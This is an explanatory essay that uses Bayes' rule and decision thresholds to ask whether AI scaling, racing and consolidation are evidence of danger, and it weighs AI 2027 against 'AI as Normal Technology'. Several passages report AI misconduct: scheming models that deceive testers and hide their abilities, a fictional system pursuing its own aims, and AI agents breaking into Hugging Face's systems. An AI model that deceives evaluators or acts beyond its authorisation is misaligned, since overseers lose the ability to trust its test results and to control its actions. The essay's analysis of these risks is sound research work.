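# Evidence standards for judging AI industry trends as signs of danger

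## What makes a trend evidence of danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems able to write, reason, program and, increasingly, carry out tasks without supervision. A few companies make the most capable systems. Researchers, governments and these companies disagree about whether the industry's development points to danger, and much of the argument concerns trends, meaning measured changes in the industry over time. Scaling is the growth in the computing power, data and money that companies put into AI, and in what the resulting systems can do. Racing is the competition among companies, and among the countries that host them, to get more capable systems before their rivals. Consolidation is the concentration of computing power, capital and leading systems in a few firms.

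People who worry about these trends fear different outcomes, the most extreme being human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote at the request of governments, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary errors and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic effects include lost jobs and weakened human judgment. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) adds the political danger that concentrated AI could help authoritarians capture power.

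A claim that a trend is evidence of danger has to specify the danger. Nobody needs a trend to show that criminals use AI for fraud, since there are already victims. Trends matter most for harms that have not happened yet, and experts disagree widely about how likely those are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Both men can see how fast the industry is growing, so their disagreement must be about something else.

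### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this the "weak likelihood principle", and medical testing is the standard illustration. A doctor needs to know how often sick patients test positive and how often healthy patients do. If nine in ten of each group test positive, a positive result is no evidence that a patient is sick.

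Bayes' theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, turns the principle into arithmetic. It is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is then:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

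The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not real. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the danger is a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control, that kills millions of people, and someone gives it a probability of 5%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) She then learns that the computing power behind AI is growing very fast. She thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing such growth if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 19 by 1.125 gives odds of about 0.059, which raises her probability only slightly, to about 5.6%.

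Suppose she learns instead that investigators have traced a run of narrowly averted disasters to AI systems. She gives this finding a 30% chance if the danger is real and a 3% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds rise from 1/19 to 10/19, and her probability rises from 5% to about 34%.

Counting cases gives the same answers. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 industries, 100 end in catastrophe and 1,900 do not. Fast growth occurs in 90 of the dangerous industries and 1,520 of the harmless ones, so only 90 of the 1,610 fast growers are dangerous. Near-disasters occur in 30 of the dangerous industries and 57 of the harmless ones, so 30 of the 87 industries with near-disasters are dangerous. Fast growth is much weaker evidence of danger than near-disasters, even though three times as many dangerous industries show it, because 80% of the harmless industries show it too.

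A dramatic trend can be weak evidence of danger because a booming, harmless industry would also grow fast. Customers would pay for its products, investors would supply capital, and its companies would buy more computers, whether or not the products will one day kill anyone. The likelihood ratio depends on whether a steep curve would be surprising in a harmless version of the same industry, not on whether it is surprising compared with ordinary life.

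Growth can still be informative, because the 80% in the example is a judgment and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose Anna and Ben both think a catastrophe unlikely, Anna because she expects AI progress to stall, and Ben because he expects companies to learn to control very capable systems. If Anna gave continued fast growth only a 30% chance in a harmless world, against the same 90% in a dangerous one, her likelihood ratio is 3, and seeing that growth should raise her estimate of catastrophe from 5% to about 14%. Ben expected the growth all along, so his estimate can stay near 5.6%. Changing his mind would take evidence about control. The same curve can therefore be strong evidence to one sceptic and almost none to another, without either of them making an arithmetic mistake.

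A slowdown would also be evidence, and on the original numbers it would be stronger evidence than continued growth. The probability of not seeing fast growth is 10% if the danger is real and 20% if it is not. The ratio is one half, so a 5% probability of danger falls to about 2.6%. If an observation raises a probability, its absence must lower it, if only slightly, so it is inconsistent to say that growth proves the danger but a slowdown would prove nothing.

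Many weak trends could add up to a strong case if each brought separate information. About twenty independent trends, each with a ratio of 1.125, would match the one sign with a ratio of 10. But scaling, racing and consolidation are not independent. The United Nations panel observes that economies of scale in modern AI push towards centralization, because only a handful of actors can afford the computing power that the most powerful systems require. Someone who has already taken scaling into account should therefore expect a fair amount of consolidation. Multiplying in a full ratio for each trend would count some of the same evidence twice.

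*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper on automating research, recommends experiments whose possible outcomes have very different probabilities under the competing hypotheses. Measuring the industry's growth more precisely does not meet this standard, because people on both sides expect roughly the same result.

### Where the starting figure comes from

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability but does not supply one. A common source is a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. The set chosen as comparable is called the reference class, and this choice can matter more than any later evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of J. Doe, an imaginary American who was alive at the start of 2000. That year, 0.87% of all Americans died, as did 8.2% of those aged 75 or over. If Doe is 80, Doe belongs to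 both groups, but the second death rate is more than nine times the first. The narrower class is clearly the better guide in this example, whereas people dispute which past technologies or events belong in the reference class for AI at all.

Human extinction poses a worse difficulty because it has never happened, so nobody can establish its relative frequency, as Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. They distinguish a frequentist conception of probability, based on how often events have occurred, from a Bayesian one, in which a probability is a judgment that a person revises as evidence comes in. Almost all scholars of existential risk use the Bayesian conception, since they have little choice. Their starting figure for extinction is therefore an opinion rather than a measurement, though it may be a careful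 and well-informed opinion.

Such opinions can depend heavily on how one asks for them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was now 1 in 30 million. As titotal notes, at least one of these answers must be wrong by orders of magnitude. Titotal concludes that estimates of this kind are too uncertain to inform anyone. That may go too far, since a question that confuses the general public need not confuse everyone. Still, the result is a good reason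 to treat the 5% in the example as only a convenience.

The effect of strong evidence also depends on the starting probability. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 50% to 91%, 5% to 34%, and 1 in 30 million to about 1 in 3 million. People often hear that a sign is ten times as probable if the danger is real as it would be if the danger were not real, and conclude that the danger is now ten times as probable as not. That is correct only for those who started at even odds. Statisticians call this error the base-rate fallacy.

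One way to judge whether to trust a person's probabilities is to check their calibration, meaning how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The check requires many forecasts with known outcomes and a formula for grading them, called a scoring rule. It therefore works for elections and product launches but not directly for extinction.

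Medical testing is also easier because doctors can measure how often sick and healthy patients test positive. Once they agree on those rates, any remaining dispute about what a result means is about the starting probability. No one has a collection of dangerous and harmless AI industries in which to count how often each kind grew fast. Two people arguing about an AI trend may therefore disagree about the starting probability, the likelihood ratio or both, and it helps if they say which.

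### False alarms, misses and the threshold for action

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of danger, they would still have to decide what to do about it, and they could make two kinds of error. A false alarm, which is acting on a danger that is not real, might mean restrictions that delay useful medicines or entrench rules that do not work. A miss, which is failing to act on a real danger, might mean a catastrophe that regulators could have prevented.

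Raising the standard of evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers, and lowering it does the reverse, so neither a high standard nor a low one is neutral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma": acting early risks useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of certain risks.

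Decision theory offers a way to set the standard. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Someone who does not act expects to lose p times the cost of a miss. Someone who acts expects to lose (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when the loss from not acting is the larger of the two, which happens when p exceeds this threshold:

action threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

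If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, the threshold for acting is a 10% probability of danger. The fast growth in the earlier example brought the probability to only 5.6%, at which the expected harm is about 0.94 from acting and 0.5 from not acting. The near-disasters brought it to 34%, at which the expected harm is about 0.66 from acting and 3.1 from not acting.

Pauker and Kassirer set out this idea for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold for treating a patient as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This is the same formula, since B is the benefit lost in a miss and H is the harm done by a false alarm. With B at 9 and H at 1, the threshold is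 again 10%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the idea to computer security, where staff must decide how to handle warnings of possible attacks. It gives a needless investigation a weight of 1 and a missed attack a weight of 10, so the threshold is 9.1%.

How probable a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on how well the precaution would work. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10 units of harm and a precaution would do 1. If the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, it is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is above 10%. If it would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 20%. A person can therefore accept that a danger is fairly probable and still oppose a given measure because it would do little good.

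People who agree on the probability can also demand quite different evidence, because they weigh the two errors differently. The table shows how strong the evidence must be for four people who all start at a probability of 5%.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Action threshold | Likelihood ratio needed to reach it from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 9 | 10% | about 2.1 |
| 19 | 5% | 1 (already at the threshold) |
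| 49 | 2% | none (already above it) |

Someone who thinks a miss and a false alarm are equally bad would act only on evidence with a likelihood ratio almost twice that of the run of near-disasters. Someone who thinks a miss is 49 times as bad would act before seeing any trend, and would need evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio below about 0.4, to change her mind. These two have no practical reason to argue about whether fast growth is alarming, because its likelihood ratio of 1.125 would not change what either of them wants to do.

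This sort of disagreement is especially sharp when extinction is at stake. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. (Jones acknowledges that the risk figures are made up.) Societies that agree on the danger can still reach different answers, depending on their risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. With low risk aversion (logarithmic utility), it is best to run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, with a gain of 57% and a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

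Jones also shows that evidence can sometimes settle such a disagreement. In his model, if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, none of these societies should use the AI at all. Learning which figure is correct would be very valuable to the society with low risk aversion, but much less so to the others, which would have stopped early anyway.

If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold drops to zero, and any possibility of extinction, however remote, justifies any precaution that does finite harm. Evidence then can't affect the decision, which is a reason to be suspicious of treating any outcome as infinitely bad. The simple formula is also limited to a choice between acting and not acting. Pauker and Kassirer allowed doctors to order a test first, so they used two thresholds. Doctors withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test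 when it is between the two, and treat immediately when it is above the higher one. Governments can likewise fund investigations before they decide on restrictions.

### Is it real, is it risky, is it enough?

Arguments about AI trends tend to conflate whether a trend is real, whether it raises the risk, and whether the risk is high enough to act on. A person can answer yes to one of these questions and no to the next.

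Establishing that a trend is real takes careful measurement. The United Nations panel notes that an AI system may have memorized the answers to a public test, in which case a rising score need not reflect a rising ability. But even proof that capability or market share is growing would not settle the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely that growth would be if AI were dangerous than if it were not.

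Whether a trend is evidence of danger depends on how it connects to a particular harm. If racing leads companies to cut safety tests short, it makes accidents more likely, so a race is also evidence that accidents are coming. A trend can also be only a symptom, as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm but does not cause it. The difference matters for policy because slowing a race reduces the risk only if the race is a cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) therefore advises comparing the pathways behind two risk assessments before comparing their final probabilities, and asking which observations would strengthen or weaken each link.

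The paper splits the probability of an existential outcome into two parts. The first is the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe multiplied by the probability that humanity then fails to avoid extinction or a comparable permanent loss. The second is the probability of reaching such an outcome without that catastrophe, for instance by gradually and permanently losing power to AI. In another invented example, two people both estimate the total at 5%. One assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 50% chance that it proves irrecoverable, and no other route. The other assumes only a 2% chance of catastrophe, with the same 50% chance that it proves irrecoverable, and adds 4% for gradual disempowerment. Although their totals match, news that a few firms now run most of the economy's important decisions through AI would worry the second person much more.

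Whether the risk is high enough to act on depends on tradeoffs and values as well as probability. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement includes no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. The signatures are therefore evidence that many experts think the risk is worth acting on, but much weaker evidence of how large they think it is.

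Statements by leading scientists can address all three questions in a few lines. In the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with its panel's report, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, says that AI capabilities are outpacing scientific understanding, which is a claim about a trend. He adds that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase. This bears on risk, but it is compatible with a probability of either 40% or 0.1%. He also urges policymakers to understand these systems, which is a modest call to act. Research costs little compared with a catastrophe, so even a low probability of catastrophe would justify it, and a reader who doubts that the risk is anywhere near 40% could still agree with him. A proposal to halt AI development would need a much higher probability to justify it, and the lack of a guarantee does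 not establish one.

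## The case for treating steep trends as a warning

Some people think AI is dangerous enough to justify sharply slowing its development, and cite its rapid progress as part of the reason. They fear a loss of control that ends in human extinction or in people permanently losing power to AI systems. Their best-known recent statement is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, released in April 2025. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI developments at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it.

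AI 2027 follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then its research. Progress accelerates, the staff understand less and less of it, and they find signs that their best system has aims of its own. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, it slows down and regains control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

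Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are even more pessimistic. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, as Bourgon's *Written statement* (2023) to the US Senate explains. They state their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

These writers differ on a good deal, but the argument from trends to danger goes roughly as follows:

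1. AI capabilities have grown steeply for years, and there is no good reason to expect them to stop now.
2. If they grow like this for a few more years, AI will be able to do AI research, and progress will then speed up.
3. Methods for controlling AI are not keeping pace.
4. Proof of catastrophic harm may therefore come too late to be of use.

Only the first step rests mainly on measurement. The second combines extrapolation with theory. A curve may suggest when AI will outperform human programmers, but nobody has observed how much faster research would then go, because no company has yet handed all its research to AI. The third compares capabilities, which people measure constantly, with control, which they measure badly. The fourth is a theoretical claim about what very capable systems would do and how much warning they would give.

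### How the AI Futures model turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on a milestone it calls the "automated coder". A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project models the growth of "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. It then estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs and when growth will reach that level.

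That requirement is hard to estimate. The original model did so using time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. If horizons double at a known pace and an automated coder needs a horizon of known length, one can count the remaining doublings to predict a date. But the project admits that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up, and the predicted date depends heavily on the answer.

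In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had continued the fast trend and that the evaluation group METR, which measures time horizons, had revised its method in a way that made the trend steeper. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

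The last of these changes differs from the others because it rests on one forecaster's impression of one model, which may well be right but is not a trend. Reducing the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months on a plain exponential. This change may therefore account for a sizeable part of an eighteen-month revision.

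In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways of estimating the date, one of which uses revenue. The leading AI developer's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. But revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power a company reserves for its customers.

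The forecasters put most weight on the other addition, "coding uplift", which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up at all, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

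months remaining = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. The table repeats the calculation with other figures the project discusses, keeping the target at 20.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
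| 1.2 (top of METR's range) | 5 months | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 5 months | 8.9 | spring 2030 |

This result is striking support for the argument, because even someone who thinks AI makes engineers only 4% faster today gets a date around 2030 if the doubling continues. But the result depends almost entirely on that condition, and the evidence for it is thin. In surveys at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, whereas the second is a geometric mean, and both are employees' own estimates. The forecasters reply that employees may well exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration would not create a rising trend. That is fair, though the exaggeration could grow if employees became more enthusiastic about the product. If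 the uplift's excess over 1 took a year to double, Kokotajlo's other figures would put the automated coder in late 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo says makes him slightly more confident. He guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift figures. Agreement among the methods is therefore some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

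The forecasters are more uncertain than their medians suggest. The model gave Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

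### How AI 2027 has fared

The scenario made dated predictions, so people can check them. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change that took a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months in reality. By August, the project put the figure at roughly 70–90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

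The rise from 65% does not show that AI sped up by that much, because the project dropped some older predictions from the calculation and changed how it graded others. The project also grades its own predictions, so the grading is not independent. Someone unconnected with the scenario maintains the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which gives each prediction a status from "Confirmed" to "Not Yet Testable" and publishes the evidence for and against it. But the tracker uses the project's grades as one of its reference points.

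Some individual predictions did well. The scenario aptly titled early 2026 "Coding Automation". It placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the AI Futures Project now estimates about seven. Other predictions failed. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring computing power for them, but the project says it would probably have heard by now if that had happened. The leading companies have weaker security than the scenario gave OpenBrain. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had not risen at all on the survey the forecasters chose.

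This is a good record overall for such a specific forecast, and anyone who dismissed AI 2027 as science fiction in 2025 should take it seriously. But the record covers only the first two steps. The scenario places its disasters in 2027 and later, so those predictions have barely been tested. The misses on China and security also matter, because the scenario's catastrophe depends on a race between governments as well as on better software.

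Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, in a 2021 blog post about the years to 2026. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the post reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

The project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in press reports about the changes. A forecaster who never revised a date in such a fast-moving field would deserve less trust, though critics sometimes treat the revisions as an embarrassment. Even so, the median dates can move by eighteen months in a single quarter, so it would be unwise to build a policy around any particular year.

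### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, applies to cautious readers who find the trends worrying but would still prefer to wait for a clearer sign. He argued that no such sign would come. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending to be unconcerned. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

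Yudkowsky's explanation is that people fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes acceptable to leave. He thought nothing could do the same for AGI, because every milestone would be open to dispute. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

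Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would recognise when a breakthrough was close, because it can feel equally remote to them whether it is decades away or almost upon them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky did not claim that "fifty years" always means two, and two examples do not establish how often experts are wrong.

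If Yudkowsky is right, the absence of an agreed alarm is no evidence that AGI is far off. But his reasoning is also a problem for the AI Futures Project, which tries to estimate when AGI will arrive. He thought confident predictions of timing were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead, and if every sign is ambiguous, a steep curve is too. His argument supports preparing early because nobody knows the date.

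Grace (2021), an AI researcher who has run large surveys of experts in the field, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but rejected its central analogy. She pointed out that fire alarms do not work the way the essay describes, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed where they were even though an alarm was sounding. In the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, ten people died in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals despite the smoke and alarms.

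More importantly, people often respond to dangers without any such alarm. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few researchers and spread as evidence accumulated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that chemicals were destroying ozone, and several countries then banned some uses of those chemicals. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, held a conference on its safety while colleagues were still objecting. Grace concludes that embarrassment slows the response to a risk but does not stop it. She thinks someone who sees little reason to act on AI should not start merely because no alarm will ever sound, but should keep reading the evidence and correct for a probable bias towards calm.

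She adds that people have to build fire alarms. Researchers could choose measurable thresholds for AI and persuade authorities to agree in advance on what to do when a system crosses one. This seems the most useful idea in the exchange, because it turns a complaint about human psychology into a practical task. Still, she says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people and suspects that coordinated action will come too late.

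In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the aftermath gives some idea of how governments respond in practice. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that within three months a legal group had sued OpenAI and a Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on "rogue AI". OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless but accepted that the breach was serious. The senators were split over whether slowing down would give China the lead. The incident fits both Yudkowsky's prediction that there would be no common alarm and Grace's prediction that there would be a response. They mainly disagree about whether such responses will add up quickly enough, which one incident cannot settle.

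### From capability to catastrophe

An obvious objection is that a forecast of capability is not a forecast of catastrophe. The AI Futures model gives dates for an automated coder and for more powerful systems, but it has no variable for whether those systems would act against people. Someone could accept every date and expect the result to be abundant, low-cost programming labor.

The project answers that automating research changes who is in charge. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and plan to get there by automating AI research. He put the chance that they will automate it by the end of 2028 at about 50%. About a thousand agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and he expects companies with automated research to run groups hundreds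 of times larger. Humans today resemble managers of AI employees, but in the future he describes, they would resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AI and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on.

The forecast matters because it sets a deadline for control. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, told the same subcommittee that the deadline is not being met. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) writes, "Capabilities are outpacing alignment." Alignment means getting AI to pursue the aims that people intend. When researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Hobbhahn also argues that the tools for detecting misaligned AI are getting worse. But there is no agreed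 unit for alignment, so "outpacing" is an expert's judgment, not a comparison of two measured rates.

Hobbhahn is particularly worried about scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people while hiding its abilities and intentions. Scheming is also the best support for the fourth step. A dangerous system that is good enough at pretending will pass the same safety test as a safe one. Once systems reach that point, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the first unmistakable evidence of danger could be a disaster. This is a serious argument for acting before there is proof, but people could abuse it to dismiss every reassuring result. To avoid that, its proponents need to specify in advance which results would reassure them, such as tests reliably exposing models that were deliberately trained to deceive.

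Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection with an argument that does not rely on dates. They argue that developers train AI to behave in certain ways but do not choose the aims that produce the behaviour. A system could perform perfectly in training and still have aims that nobody intended. If it were far more capable than humanity, it would achieve those aims, and its makers would have no second attempt. On this view, the outcome is easier to predict than the timing. Trends affect how urgent the problem is but have little bearing on whether it exists, and a slowdown in AI progress would only postpone it.

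How alarming a steep trend is depends on one's theory of what happens after AI research is automated, and the trend can't supply that theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run of fast progress raises someone's probability of automation by 2030 from 40% to 60%. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with automation by 2030 and 5% otherwise, her overall probability of catastrophe rises from 11% to 14%. A second person may accept the same trend and dates but put the chance of catastrophe at 2% either way, perhaps because he regards AI as a normal technology that institutions will have time to control, so his estimate would not change.

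The project treats catastrophe as avoidable. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. A delay of more than a decade would have major drawbacks, and to justify it the project has to defend both its dates and its account of what automated research would lead to.

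## The case for judging AI by the record of earlier technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, which institutions will have time to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay two weeks after AI 2027 appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this is much help in predicting what will happen to society.

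They call AI normal in the sense that it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades. This sense of normal covers technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers, put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If AI is normal in this sense, the dangers that deserve most attention are ones that earlier technologies also brought, such as inequality, lost jobs and concentrated power. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI systems acting against their makers' intentions by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

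### From invention to adoption

The argument starts from research on how earlier inventions spread. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using the product, and organizations have to change how they work. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, identifies a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
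|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The language models behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much AI helps professionals | Unreliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms |

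Benchmarks measure only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting of legal requests by subject. But filings are hard to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy, while sorting is easy to grade because it has clear right answers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this pattern holds generally, and that rapid gains on benchmarks therefore consistently make AI look more useful than it is.

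Products that can do serious damage take a long time to perfect. The program AlphaZero could play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through experience, but that took more than two decades because the experience had to come from real roads, and safety limited how fast companies could gather it.

Counting users overstates how quickly people are adopting AI. By 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day.

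Organizations are even slower to adapt. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Radiology suggests that AI can follow the same pattern. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Ethan Zuckerman reported in Prospect in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. According to Narayanan, nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain the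 continued demand for them. A roughly correct forecast of AI's capabilities can therefore still be a poor guide to what happens in hospitals.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology needs 2 years of invention, 3 of product development, 5 of early adoption and 10 of adaptation, or 20 years in all. Making invention ten times faster would shorten the total only to 18.2 years. If AI also halved the time the other stages took, the total would fall to 9.2 years. So the dispute is mostly about whether AI can speed up the later stages, which a benchmark score does not show.

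This is why Narayanan and Kapoor told readers in 2025 not to adopt their view merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough the next day should not count against that view. They are in the same position as Ben in the earlier example, who expected fast progress all along.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast offers them some support. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but a very good one, and he did much worse on the later stages than on the first.

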